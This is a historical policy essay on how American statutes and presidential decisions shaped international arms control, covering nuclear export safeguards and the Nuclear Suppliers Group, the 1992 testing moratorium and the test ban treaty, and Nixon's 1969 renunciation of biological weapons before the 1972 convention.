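Section 128 introduced a ban on nuclear exports to any state without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA applied safeguards to all that state's peaceful nuclear activities. Congress gave customers some time to adjust, since the rule covered licence applications filed more than eighteen months after the Act became law. The president could waive the condition if refusing an export would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims. But the first waiver for a reactor or its fuel had to go to Congress, which had sixty days to block it. Another section ended exports to any state without nuclear weapons that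 tested a device or abandoned its safeguards after the Act took effect.

Congress also wanted other governments to change their rules. It told the president to negotiate common sanctions with other countries and to seek an international fuel authority that would supply only states with full-scope safeguards. The authority was never set up. The Act also required the president to start a programme "immediately to renegotiate" existing agreements (U.S. Code, *Renegotiation of agreements for cooperation*).

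The renegotiations were slow. Euratom's existing agreement did not give the United States the veto over reprocessing that the Act required, and Euratom would not readily concede one. The Act let the president extend an exemption one year at a time, and presidents did so every year from 1980 to 1995.

India was the hardest case. In 1963 the United States had promised to supply fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license new shipments in 1980, but President Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted to block the fuel, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow it. India still did not accept the full-scope safeguards that the United States required, and in 1982 France agreed to supply Tarapur instead, requiring safeguards only on that plant.

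### Why other suppliers held back

Strulak attributes the delay mainly to commercial interest. In 1979, for example, Argentina bought a reactor from West Germany instead of Canada, whose demand for full-scope safeguards counted against its bid. By then the American near-monopoly on fuel was also ending, as European enrichment plants came into operation and the Soviet Union sold enrichment services to western Europe.

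Stewart puts more weight on France, whose governments regarded the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and did not want to tie exports to it. French officials were willing to harmonise the rules so that suppliers did not undercut each other, but not to create a formal organisation. They also worried that developing countries would think the exporters were acting together against them. This explanation fits France, but commercial interest explains the delay in West Germany and Japan better than any objection of principle. Both had joined the treaty in the 1970s and accepted full-scope safeguards at home, yet they did not require them of customers until 1990 and 1989 respectively.

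American policy contributed too. Carter was mainly concerned with reprocessing and promoted an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, which moved the discussion away from the Group. Joseph Nye, who was responsible for non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, told Stewart that the study was a way to put off the full-scope question. The Group, the suppliers' main forum, met in September 1977 and not again until 1991. Congress ordered the president to negotiate with other suppliers six months into that gap.

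The gap made it harder to deal with Pakistan, which was buying ordinary industrial equipment for an enrichment plant. In 1978 British ministers decided to control exports of inverters, electrical devices that can drive centrifuges at high speed, and British diplomats approached eleven other governments about doing the same. Over the next decade some countries adopted controls on equipment with both civil and nuclear uses, but their rules varied widely because nobody coordinated them.

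### Iraq, France and the agreement of 1992

The Group met again in The Hague in March 1991. On 3 April 1992, in Warsaw, its 27 members adopted the *Statement on full scope safeguards* (1992), which the IAEA circulated. They agreed to make full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports to states without nuclear weapons, with exceptions for safety and existing contracts. They also adopted controls on about 65 kinds of equipment and material with both civil and nuclear uses.

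| Rule | Exporters it applies to | What the importer must open to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | American | American supplies, on the terms of each agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article III(2), 1968 | All parties to the treaty | Supplied material, and material used or made in supplied equipment |
| Suppliers' guidelines, published 1978 | Fifteen governments, without legal force | Supplied items and material made with them, including in plants built with supplied sensitive technology |
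| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, 1978 | American | All peaceful nuclear activities |
| Warsaw statement, 1992 | 27 governments, without legal force | All current and future peaceful nuclear activities |

Many accounts credit the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme for the 1991 meeting in The Hague, and Stewart calls it the main reason. Iraq had bought much of what it needed from members of the Group. But inspectors did not uncover the scale of Iraq's enrichment work until that summer, after the meeting. Suspicions about Iraq and the war over Kuwait were already enough to bring governments together. Strulak recalls a common view forming by late 1990 that controls on dual-use equipment needed tightening, and says the war made this urgent.

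Iraq's case explains the equipment controls better than the full-scope rule. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and already had full-scope safeguards, so the new condition would not have prevented any sale to it. Iraqi scientists had worked at undeclared sites, and inspectors normally visited only places that were supposed to contain nuclear material. The remedy was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. It lets the IAEA inspect places such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, take environmental samples and follow up on questions at undeclared sites.

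The full-scope rule built on existing national policies. Strulak lists eight countries that adopted it on their own: Canada in 1976, Australia and Sweden in 1977, the United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1978, Japan in 1989 and Germany in 1990. After the Warsaw meeting, British officials noted that most members had already announced some version of the rule, although the terms varied and "implementation has been patchy". A committee at the treaty's 1990 review conference had also asked suppliers to require full-scope safeguards.

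The United States was therefore not the first country to demand full-scope safeguards. Canada, whose reactor India had used, had done so more than a year earlier. The American law applied to a larger exporter, and after 1978 American negotiators could not offer weaker terms as a general policy. But Japan did not act until eleven years later, so it is hard to credit the law with much direct pressure.

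The wording of the Warsaw statement does not point to the American law either, because both texts appear to take their language from the treaty. Section 128 covers activities in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "carried out under the control of such state", which closely follows Article III, paragraph 1 of the treaty. The Warsaw statement also differs from the American law in requiring an agreement that covers future activities, whereas the American law depends on what is under safeguards at the time of export. The 1978 Act was therefore a precedent for the Group's rule but was not its model.

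France's change of position made agreement possible. By March 1991 it had let other governments know it was ready to accept the condition, and it joined the treaty in August 1992. Stewart links the decision to Iraq and to the end of the Cold War, which made President de Gaulle's old objections look out of date. Exporters also stood to lose fewer sales under the rule than before. South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, and Argentina and Brazil agreed that year to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. Few potential customers still refused, mainly India, Pakistan and Israel.

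American influence is easier to see in the earlier steps. The 1954 Act was the model for supplying reactors in return for inspection, Eisenhower proposed the IAEA, and Kissinger convened the suppliers. The full-scope condition has never become a treaty rule. The 1995 conference of the treaty's parties endorsed it, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's history. A decade later the Zangger Committee was still only discussing it, according to a United Nations document (2005). UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all states to control exports of weapons-related materials but does not require full-scope safeguards.

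### The exemption for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to open civil nuclear trade between their countries. India had tested more weapons in 1998 and was still outside the treaty, so American law forbade the deal. In 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which allowed the president to waive the full-scope condition for India. The waiver depended on several steps, including a consensus decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group to permit exports to India.

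India offered to separate its civil and military programmes and put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. Supporters argued that this would bring more of India's nuclear industry under inspection than three decades of refusing to trade had. Opponents replied that India would gain the benefits of the treaty without giving up its weapons, and that imported fuel would free Indian uranium for bombs. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the Group members that asked for tighter conditions. The Group agreed to the exemption on 6 September 2008, after India's foreign minister reaffirmed the country's voluntary moratorium on testing.

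The Group had formed because of India's first test and now made an exception for India at American request. American law again changed before the international rules, and this time the link between them was explicit, because Congress had made the Group's consent a condition of the American waiver. The United States gained little trade from the exemption. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) notes that no American company has sold India a reactor since the deal, and India's 2010 liability law was one obstacle. China, which had joined the Group in 2004, went ahead with more reactors for Pakistan, saying that an agreement made before it joined covered them.

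### Saudi Arabia and other new partners

The United States has 26 section 123 agreements covering 50 countries, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Agreements with the Philippines and Singapore took effect in 2024, and both countries already had an Additional Protocol. Bangladesh signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation in September 2026. ETV Bharat (2026, in Urdu) did not specify whether it falls under section 123.

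The agreement with Saudi Arabia, which the two governments announced on 22 July 2026, is a bigger departure. It would run for 30 years and allow the sale of American reactors. Saudi Arabia meets the full-scope condition because it belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but it has refused the Additional Protocol. The United States accepted a separate arrangement that would give IAEA inspectors short-notice access to sites involved in the cooperation. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the agreement, argues that inspectors might be unable to visit undeclared sites, the weakness that Iraq had exposed.

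The agreement could also allow uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia. Enrichment could begin only after a joint two-year study and could not exceed 5 percent, or 20 percent after a further study. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States, terms that American officials came to call the "gold standard". Congress never made those terms compulsory, but in a defence law for 2020 it required the president to submit a report justifying any new agreement without an Additional Protocol. The administration submitted that report in November 2025.

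The Saudi terms may also conflict with a rule that the United States promoted. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that members should export enrichment or reprocessing technology only to states with an Additional Protocol or, until they have one, suitable safeguards such as a regional inspection system. The guideline is not binding, and it is debatable whether the Saudi arrangement would satisfy it. Saudi Arabia has long said it could turn to China or Russia, whose standards differ (Cyprus Mail, *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*, 2026). The Arms Control Association responds that both belong to the Group and neither has sold Saudi Arabia enrichment technology. Russia also prefers to sell fuel for the life of its reactors, which gives it a commercial reason not to help customers make their own. But if the United States sets the rule aside, China and Russia have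 less reason to follow it.

President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. It will take effect in mid-December 2026 unless both houses pass a resolution against it and override any veto. ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Senate expected to vote within days. Congressional aides predicted a close vote but doubted that opponents could override a veto. Democrats will control both houses from January, and the resolution's sponsors have promised to seek tighter conditions then. The Emirates may also want different terms, since their agreement lets them ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another non-nuclear state in the Middle East a better deal.

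## Nuclear testing: the 1992 moratorium law and the test ban treaty

Export controls aim to stop more countries from building nuclear weapons. A test ban also limits the countries that already have them, because designers have little confidence in a new type of warhead that nobody has exploded. By its own count, the United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 (Congressional Research Service, 2020). It has conducted none since, although the treaty that bans all nuclear tests has never entered into force.

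### Earlier halts

A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, which one state declares or several agree on. The first moratorium on nuclear testing began in 1958. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March, and the United States and Britain stopped at the end of October, when the three governments opened treaty talks in Geneva. The talks stalled over inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1963 the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they continued testing underground. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout explain this treaty better than the halt, which had collapsed two years earlier.

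President Carter began talks on a complete test ban with the Soviet Union and Britain in 1977. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history that Rebecca Johnson wrote for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how American opponents weakened the proposal. The weapons laboratories argued that they needed occasional tests to confirm that the stockpile worked, and military chiefs argued that the Soviet Union could hide small explosions. Carter reduced the proposed ban to five years and then three. The talks stopped after Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election.

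The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally halted nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Reagan refused to join, and Gorbachev extended the halt through 1986 before the Soviet military forced a return to testing. The halt produced no treaty, but von Hippel (2019), in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, credits it with a substantial effect on Western public opinion.

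In October 1991 Gorbachev declared another halt, this one for a year. By then protesters in Kazakhstan had forced the main Soviet test site to close. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia continued the halt and asked the United States to reciprocate, and France suspended its tests in April 1992. Von Hippel describes the American law as a response to the Russian halt. The United States was therefore following other nuclear powers when it stopped testing.

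### What Congress enacted

Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell sponsored the amendment that created the American moratorium. Hatfield, a Republican, had visited Hiroshima as a naval officer a month after the bombing. The amendment became part of a spending bill that also funded the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, and President George H. W. Bush signed the bill a month before an election. Thomas Graham, then general counsel of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which negotiated US arms treaties, writes in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021) that Bush signed because of the accelerator. In his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (1992), Bush called the testing provision "highly objectionable" and promised to seek its replacement.

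Section 507 of *Public Law 102-377* (1992) prohibited underground nuclear testing from 1 October 1992 until 1 July 1993, which gave the government nine months to review whether it needed more tests.

After the moratorium, the United States could conduct at most 15 tests, with no more than five in any reporting period. The president first had to send Congress a report and wait 90 days, during which Congress could pass a resolution to stop the tests. Most of the tests had to be of warheads with new safety features, such as explosives that are very hard to set off by accident. One test in each period could check the reliability of another warhead, if the president certified that this was vital to national security. One test in each period could also be British, and it counted towards the total. Britain had no test site and used Nevada, so the law also limited British tests.

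The cap was a compromise over safety tests, all of which Senator Bennett Johnston's committee wanted to exempt from the moratorium. Johnston, who managed the bill, argued that most American warheads lacked modern safety features and placed a list of 32 nuclear weapons accidents in the Congressional Record. None had caused a nuclear explosion, but two, at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, had scattered radioactive material widely.

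Section 507 also required the president to report by 1 March each year, with a schedule for resuming testing talks with Russia and a plan for achieving a multilateral ban on all tests by 30 September 1996. Congress thus required a plan but did not order the conclusion of a treaty, though officials read the law as requiring more. A White House press note of July 1993 said that the amendment had directed the negotiation of a ban by 1996. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, said in an oral history published by ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, that Congress had "in effect enjoined" the administration to finish by that date.

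The law banned American underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case the ban is lifted. This is a reciprocity clause, which makes a national restriction depend on what other states do. The House had earlier passed a one-year halt that would end if the former Soviet Union tested, while Hatfield's text of 3 August 1992 had no exception for foreign tests. Graham recalls drafts that named Russia, and says the sponsors broadened the wording as a concession to the White House, which hoped that a Chinese test would free the United States to continue testing.

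The broader wording made the restriction easy to end, because a test by any country would lift it, even one with a small arsenal that posed little threat to the United States. The clause does not define a nuclear test, specify who decides whether one has taken place, or include a procedure for restoring the ban. Bush objected that it made American testing depend on another country's actions instead of American security needs. Treaty supporters could see this as an advantage, since other governments knew that if they tested, the United States could too.

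### The decision to stop testing

On 19 January 1993, the day before Bush left office, his administration sent Congress a report with no plan for a test ban. Bill Clinton, who had promised during the election campaign to pursue a ban, told Congress that the report did not comply with the law. In March, Clinton's national security adviser ordered a review in the White House document *U.S. Policy on Nuclear Testing and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993). The review was to assess whether other states would agree to a ban by 30 September 1996 and how much progress on a ban would help to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a decision due in 1995. The order is strong evidence that Congress had set the government's timetable, because officials wrote it at the time for their own use.

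The law did not settle whether testing would resume in July. Graham, who had become the agency's acting director, found that all the other national security agencies wanted to conduct the 15 tests. The secretaries of state and defense treated the 15-test cap as an argument for testing, saying it was a political deal and the government should use it. In May the Los Angeles Times reported in *Clinton May OK Resuming Underground Nuclear Tests* that the administration was moving towards limited tests.

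Congress's conditions on the tests helped Graham's side because the military did not want to buy the safety features that most of the tests were supposed to check. Graham says those features would have cost about $6 billion. Von Hippel, who advised Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary that spring, recalls that the Navy had rejected safer explosives for its submarine missiles. O'Leary concluded that the stockpile was safe without the tests and surprised her department by refusing to approve them.

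The laboratories had helped defeat Carter's proposal, but they accepted this decision in return for money. According to von Hippel, the director of one laboratory said they could live without tests if they were paid as much for not testing as for testing. The White House guaranteed the weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year, and the laboratories used the money for powerful computers, lasers and experiments without nuclear explosions.

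On 3 July Clinton extended the moratorium until at least September 1994, provided that no other country tested. He said testing would undermine American efforts against proliferation and lead other countries to resume. Graham had made the same argument in the cabinet-level meetings, warning that the Non-Proliferation Treaty could hardly become permanent while all five recognised nuclear powers were testing.

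American satellites soon detected Chinese preparations for a test. In the Department of Energy's *Memorandum for the President of the United States* (1993), dated 17 September, O'Leary urged Clinton not to resume testing. She argued that the threat of American tests would not change China's plans, that preparing them would take six to nine months, and that resuming would probably have a "domino effect" on the other nuclear powers. China tested on 5 October, breaking Clinton's condition for continuing the moratorium. Clinton ordered preparations for possible tests in 1994, but the United States conducted none because officials had decided that testing in response would do more harm than restraint.

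### The timetable of the treaty

The Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum for arms control talks in Geneva, negotiated the treaty. It works by consensus, and for years it had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a test ban.

| Date | United States | Conference on Disarmament and other international bodies |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | The nine-month halt begins | No mandate to negotiate a ban |
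| July to August 1993 | Clinton extends the halt on 3 July | The Conference decides on 10 August to negotiate a ban |
| January 1994 | The halt continues | Negotiations begin |
| May 1995 | The halt continues | Parties extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely and call for a test ban by 1996 |
| August 1995 | Clinton decides to seek a ban on explosions of any size | France had announced the same position the day before |
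| September 1996 | The law bars underground tests after 30 September, with its exception for foreign tests | The General Assembly adopts the treaty on 10 September, and it opens for signature on 24 September |

The five recognised nuclear powers also negotiated privately among themselves. Ledogar recalls that they were mainly interested in what the treaty would still allow, since they intended to keep and maintain their weapons. The United States wanted to permit explosions equivalent to four or five pounds of TNT. Russia proposed up to 10 tons and France at one point 200 tons. Russian and Chinese negotiators objected to the American figure because only the United States could learn much from such small explosions. In the White House's *Statement by the President on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), Clinton gave up the American exception and chose a ban on nuclear explosions of any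 size.

India had supported a test ban since the 1950s but rejected this one because it wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarmament and to stop simulating explosions. In August 1996 it blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia then submitted the text to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, six days before the date in the American law.

### How far the law drove the treaty

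The law came 15 months before the negotiations, but the idea of a comprehensive ban was much older. The 1963 treaty's preamble had already committed its parties to seek an end to all tests, and non-nuclear states had asked for one ever since. American legislators were also responding to a Russian halt to testing.

The treaty's main article prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", wording that closely follows the 1963 treaty and does not come from the American law. The American statute covers only underground tests and does not set a minimum yield, so negotiators could not use it to settle the yield question, which divided the nuclear powers. The treaty also has a worldwide monitoring system and on-site inspections, neither of which is in section 507. Negotiators did not copy the statute's reciprocity clause, so the ban does not lapse automatically if another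 country tests. However, a state can withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and another country's test could be such an event.

The best evidence that the 1992 law influenced the treaty is Congress's deadline of 30 September 1996. American tests would stop after that date whether or not a treaty existed, so the administration had good reason to bind the other nuclear powers by then. Ledogar's interview and the March 1993 directive both connect the deadline to American negotiating policy. Ledogar's memory is not always accurate, and he gives the wrong year for the Senate's later vote on the treaty, but the directive confirms the connection.

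The Non-Proliferation Treaty created separate pressure for a test ban. Johnson argues that its 25-year limit gave non-nuclear states unprecedented leverage over the nuclear powers as the 1995 decision on extending it approached. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) reports that the Mexican chair tried to finish the test ban before the 1995 conference, but the nuclear powers prevented this. Many states therefore wanted a treaty earlier than Congress did. The conference itself called for a ban by 1996, which would have set a deadline even without the American one.

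The end of the Cold War made agreement easier, but it did not end American testing by itself. Bush still wanted to test when he signed the law, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Clinton's election mattered too, because a president who opposed a ban could have used the 15 tests the law allowed and submitted treaty plans without pursuing them. The law changed American policy and set a date for ending tests, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave other countries a way to press all five nuclear powers for a ban. Countries could probably have agreed on a test ban treaty in the 1990s without the law, but American negotiators would have been in a weaker position if their country had been testing in Nevada.

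The American halt did not persuade France or China to stop testing early. China conducted eight tests between October 1993 and July 1996, and France conducted six in 1995 and 1996. Both intended to finish before a treaty banned testing. Because these tests took place before 30 September 1996, they did not trigger the exception in the American law.

### Why the treaty is not in force

The treaty takes effect 180 days after ratification by 44 named states, all of which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Russia, China and Britain wanted a strict condition so that India, Pakistan and Israel could not stay outside while others gave up testing. As a result, any one of the 44 can keep the treaty out of force. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention's condition for taking effect was much easier to meet.

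The United States Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval required 67 in favour. Opponents argued that the laboratories could not guarantee old warheads without tests, that other countries could cheat undetected, and that the treaty would do little to stop proliferation. Von Hippel attributes the defeat partly to Senator Jon Kyl, who had quietly collected commitments from fellow Republicans to vote against the treaty, and to the majority leader, Trent Lott, who allowed too little time for supporters to build public backing.

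By 2019, 36 of the 44 states had ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. Von Hippel thinks the other seven would probably ratify if the United States did. This may be too optimistic about India and North Korea, which have reasons of their own for staying out.

Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in November 2023, raising to nine the number of ratifications still needed for the treaty to enter into force. President Vladimir Putin presented the step as matching the position of the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Russia remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did. Since 1996, U.S. restraint had likewise depended on other countries not testing.

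### Restraint in practice and in law

In practice, the nuclear powers have almost stopped testing. The United States has not tested since September 1992, and Britain, China, France and Russia have announced no test since 1996. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998 and then declared moratoria. Only North Korea has openly tested this century, six times between 2006 and 2017. The treaty's organisation has built most of its monitoring network although the treaty is not yet in force, and its stations detected the North Korean explosions. Governments later took a similar approach in space, individually pledging not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests.

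The legal position is much weaker. Most states without nuclear weapons have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them, but the test ban treaty is not yet in force. Its signatories have a duty not to defeat its purpose, which arguably rules out a test explosion. It is harder to show that customary international law bans testing, because the nuclear powers have usually described their moratoria as voluntary policy rather than legal obligation. In 2015 Graham and three colleagues sought a Security Council resolution that would have prohibited all tests. Several Council members liked the idea but would not propose it without American approval, which they did not get. In 2016 the Council passed a resolution that only called on states to refrain from testing.

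Even the American statute offers less protection than it seems to. On the plain wording of its reciprocity clause, the prohibition ended when India tested in 1998. Congress has not reset the clause, and it kept the 1996 date when it moved the provision to another part of the code in a defence law of December 2025, as the U.S. Code's *Testing of Nuclear Weapons* shows. For most of the period since 1998, the American moratorium has therefore depended on presidents choosing not to test and on Congress not funding tests.

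### Trump's announcement and its aftermath

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had instructed the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) explained that the announcement was confusing because the Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads and already does so in many ways without nuclear explosions. Some listeners thought Trump meant missile tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in early November that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, while Trump said in an interview that Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were all testing and the United States should too. Putin then ordered officials to prepare proposals on possible Russian tests.

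Trump's claim exposes a gap in the 1992 clause, which does not say how to verify a foreign test. The State Department had already questioned whether Russia and China were keeping to a zero-yield standard. The suspected explosions are very small and hard to detect, and Russia and China deny conducting them. The clause would let a president rely on such a suspicion to resume testing, though the 1998 tests already met its condition.

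The *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in November 2025, would require Congress to approve any return to explosive testing. It keeps a foreign test as a condition but counts only tests conducted after the bill becomes law, so the 1998 tests would no longer count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes allowing tests only for technical reasons.

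The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosion since Trump's announcement. On 30 September 2026 it detonated conventional explosives in a large cavity about 300 metres under the Nevada site. A cavity muffles the shock that an explosion sends through the surrounding rock, so the experiment produced data for detecting hidden nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to allegations that China conducts nuclear tests in this way. *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* (Türkiye Gazetesi) noted afterwards that the US government had still not clearly said whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

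Experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use their tests to close their gap in knowledge with the United States. China has conducted about 45 tests and the United States 1,054, so China would probably learn more from a new series.

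## Biological weapons: the American renunciation of 1969 and the 1972 convention

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without a vote in Congress, unlike the later suspension of American nuclear tests, which Congress imposed by statute. Two and a half years after Nixon's decision, governments began signing a convention that banned biological weapons.

Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or other organisms to cause disease in people, animals or crops. Some of these organisms pass from person to person, so an attack on one country could start a pandemic. Toxins, such as botulinum toxin, are poisons that living things make. They cannot reproduce, so they harm only those exposed to them.

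The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The proposal originally covered only gas, and negotiators added biological weapons at Poland's suggestion, according to a note on the 1972 convention written for the UN by Tuzmukhamedov (2021), a professor of international law. The Protocol did not forbid states from making or storing these weapons, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate with them. The United States had signed the Protocol but not ratified it.

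### What Nixon decided

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons policy in April 1969, and Nixon announced the outcome on 25 November. The National Security Council's top-secret *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) gave government departments their instructions. Nixon renounced all use of biological weapons, even in retaliation, but he renounced only the first use of chemical weapons and kept a stockpile as a deterrent. He limited biological research to defence, though the memorandum allowed work on offensive methods needed to design defences.

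That day Nixon asked Laird to recommend how to dispose of the weapons but did not order their destruction. The military destroyed the stocks between 1971 and 1973. The stocks included more than 200 pounds of anthrax, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a guide to the declassified documents.

Nixon's renunciation was a presidential decision, not a statute. Congress had legislated on the subject six days earlier, in a military procurement act. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) says the act restricted the transport, purchase, disposal and testing of lethal chemical agents and all biological ones, but it did not forbid the government to possess biological weapons. Nixon's decision carried no criminal penalty, and a later president could have reversed it with another memorandum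 until the United States ratified the convention in 1975. That year a Senate inquiry found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of agents and toxins despite the ban. Wampler says the stock included 100 grams of anthrax.

### Why he decided it

In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

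The declassified papers add more practical reasons. Laird wanted the review because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow. American forces were using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died in Utah near an army nerve gas test. The president's science advisers recommended ending the offensive programme and destroying the stocks. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had been Henry Kissinger's colleague at Harvard, sent him studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of little use. Nixon also had nuclear weapons, and his speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would use them to answer a germ attack.

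Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist, gave another explanation in *Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. American planners feared that hostile countries would acquire biological weapons as a cheap substitute for nuclear ones. By giving up biological weapons, Nixon could suggest that they had little military value, although secret American trials had shown that they could kill on a large scale. If Tucker is right, a treaty was a natural next step because it would bind the countries that Nixon hoped to discourage. The fear of criticism is easier to document because Laird put it in writing.

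The November decision did not make clear whether it covered toxins. Officials disagreed about whether to count them as biological weapons, because organisms make them but chemists could in principle synthesise them. The army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. Gerard Smith, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in a memorandum, *U.S. Policy on Toxins*, that keeping toxin weapons as an option would damage the credibility of Nixon's announcement and make it harder to win support for Britain's draft convention. He recommended renouncing all toxins, however they were made, and Nixon did so in February 1970. American officials were therefore already adjusting national policy to suit a treaty that another government had proposed.

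### The British draft and the Soviet change of position

Britain had given up its offensive programme by the late 1950s, though it had no law against biological weapons. On 6 August 1968 it presented a working paper to the disarmament committee in Geneva (CBW Events, *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*). The paper proposed dealing with biological weapons first and chemical weapons later. Governments had discussed the two together for years without result, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, credits the paper with helping to break the impasse. Chemical weapons were the harder problem because armies still valued them and industry used many of the same ingredients.

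Britain followed with a full draft on 10 July 1969. The government told Parliament that it would have banned the use, production and possession of biological weapons (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*). Nixon's November memorandum committed the United States to the draft's principles and objectives. Kissinger telephoned the British embassy with the news a day before the announcement, according to summaries in the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

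The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, as did many non-aligned states. The Press' *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971) reported that the Soviet Union had criticised the British draft for two years. On 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union presented a similar draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins.

Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff offered an explanation the same day in a memorandum, *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*. The Soviet ambassador had hinted that his government might change its position once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol, which Nixon had sent to the Senate. Guhin concluded that the Soviet government expected ratification fairly soon. But reports that month suggested that the Senate committee would delay the Protocol, and some American and British delegates thought this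 made a Soviet concession less likely. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975. The Soviet Union may have been more interested in better relations generally than in ratification, since the two governments were also negotiating limits on nuclear missiles.

American and Soviet negotiators then worked on the text privately and presented identical drafts on 5 August 1971. In *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, Sims (2001) argues that the negotiators removed much of what was valuable in the British version. He blames Nixon and especially Kissinger, who wanted to finish the convention quickly so that they could conclude the missile talks.

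| | British drafts, 1969–1970 | Nixon's decisions, 1969–1970 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Banned | Renounced | No explicit ban in the articles |
| Production and possession | Banned | Offensive programme ended | Banned |
| Toxins | Added in 1970 | Added in February 1970 | Banned |
| Research | Some limits | Defensive only, including offensive methods needed for defence | Not mentioned |
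| Suspected breaches | UN Secretary-General could investigate some of them | American intelligence agencies watch other countries | Complaint to the Security Council |

No other Western state would co-sponsor the August text. Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain joined only in September, after revisions. The General Assembly approved the convention on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. States began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975, once 22 states had ratified it, including Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, as the convention required.

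Under Article I, parties undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban is defined by purpose, a laboratory may keep anthrax to make a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and the ban also covers organisms that did not exist in 1972. Parties must destroy any weapons they have or convert them to peaceful purposes.

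### How much the renunciation contributed

The British proposal came before both the American decision and the convention. It was a draft treaty, so the template for the convention was not a national law. Joseph Godber, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in April 1972 that the convention was "the result of a British initiative" (Hansard, 1972). The dates support him, though a British minister had reasons to say this.

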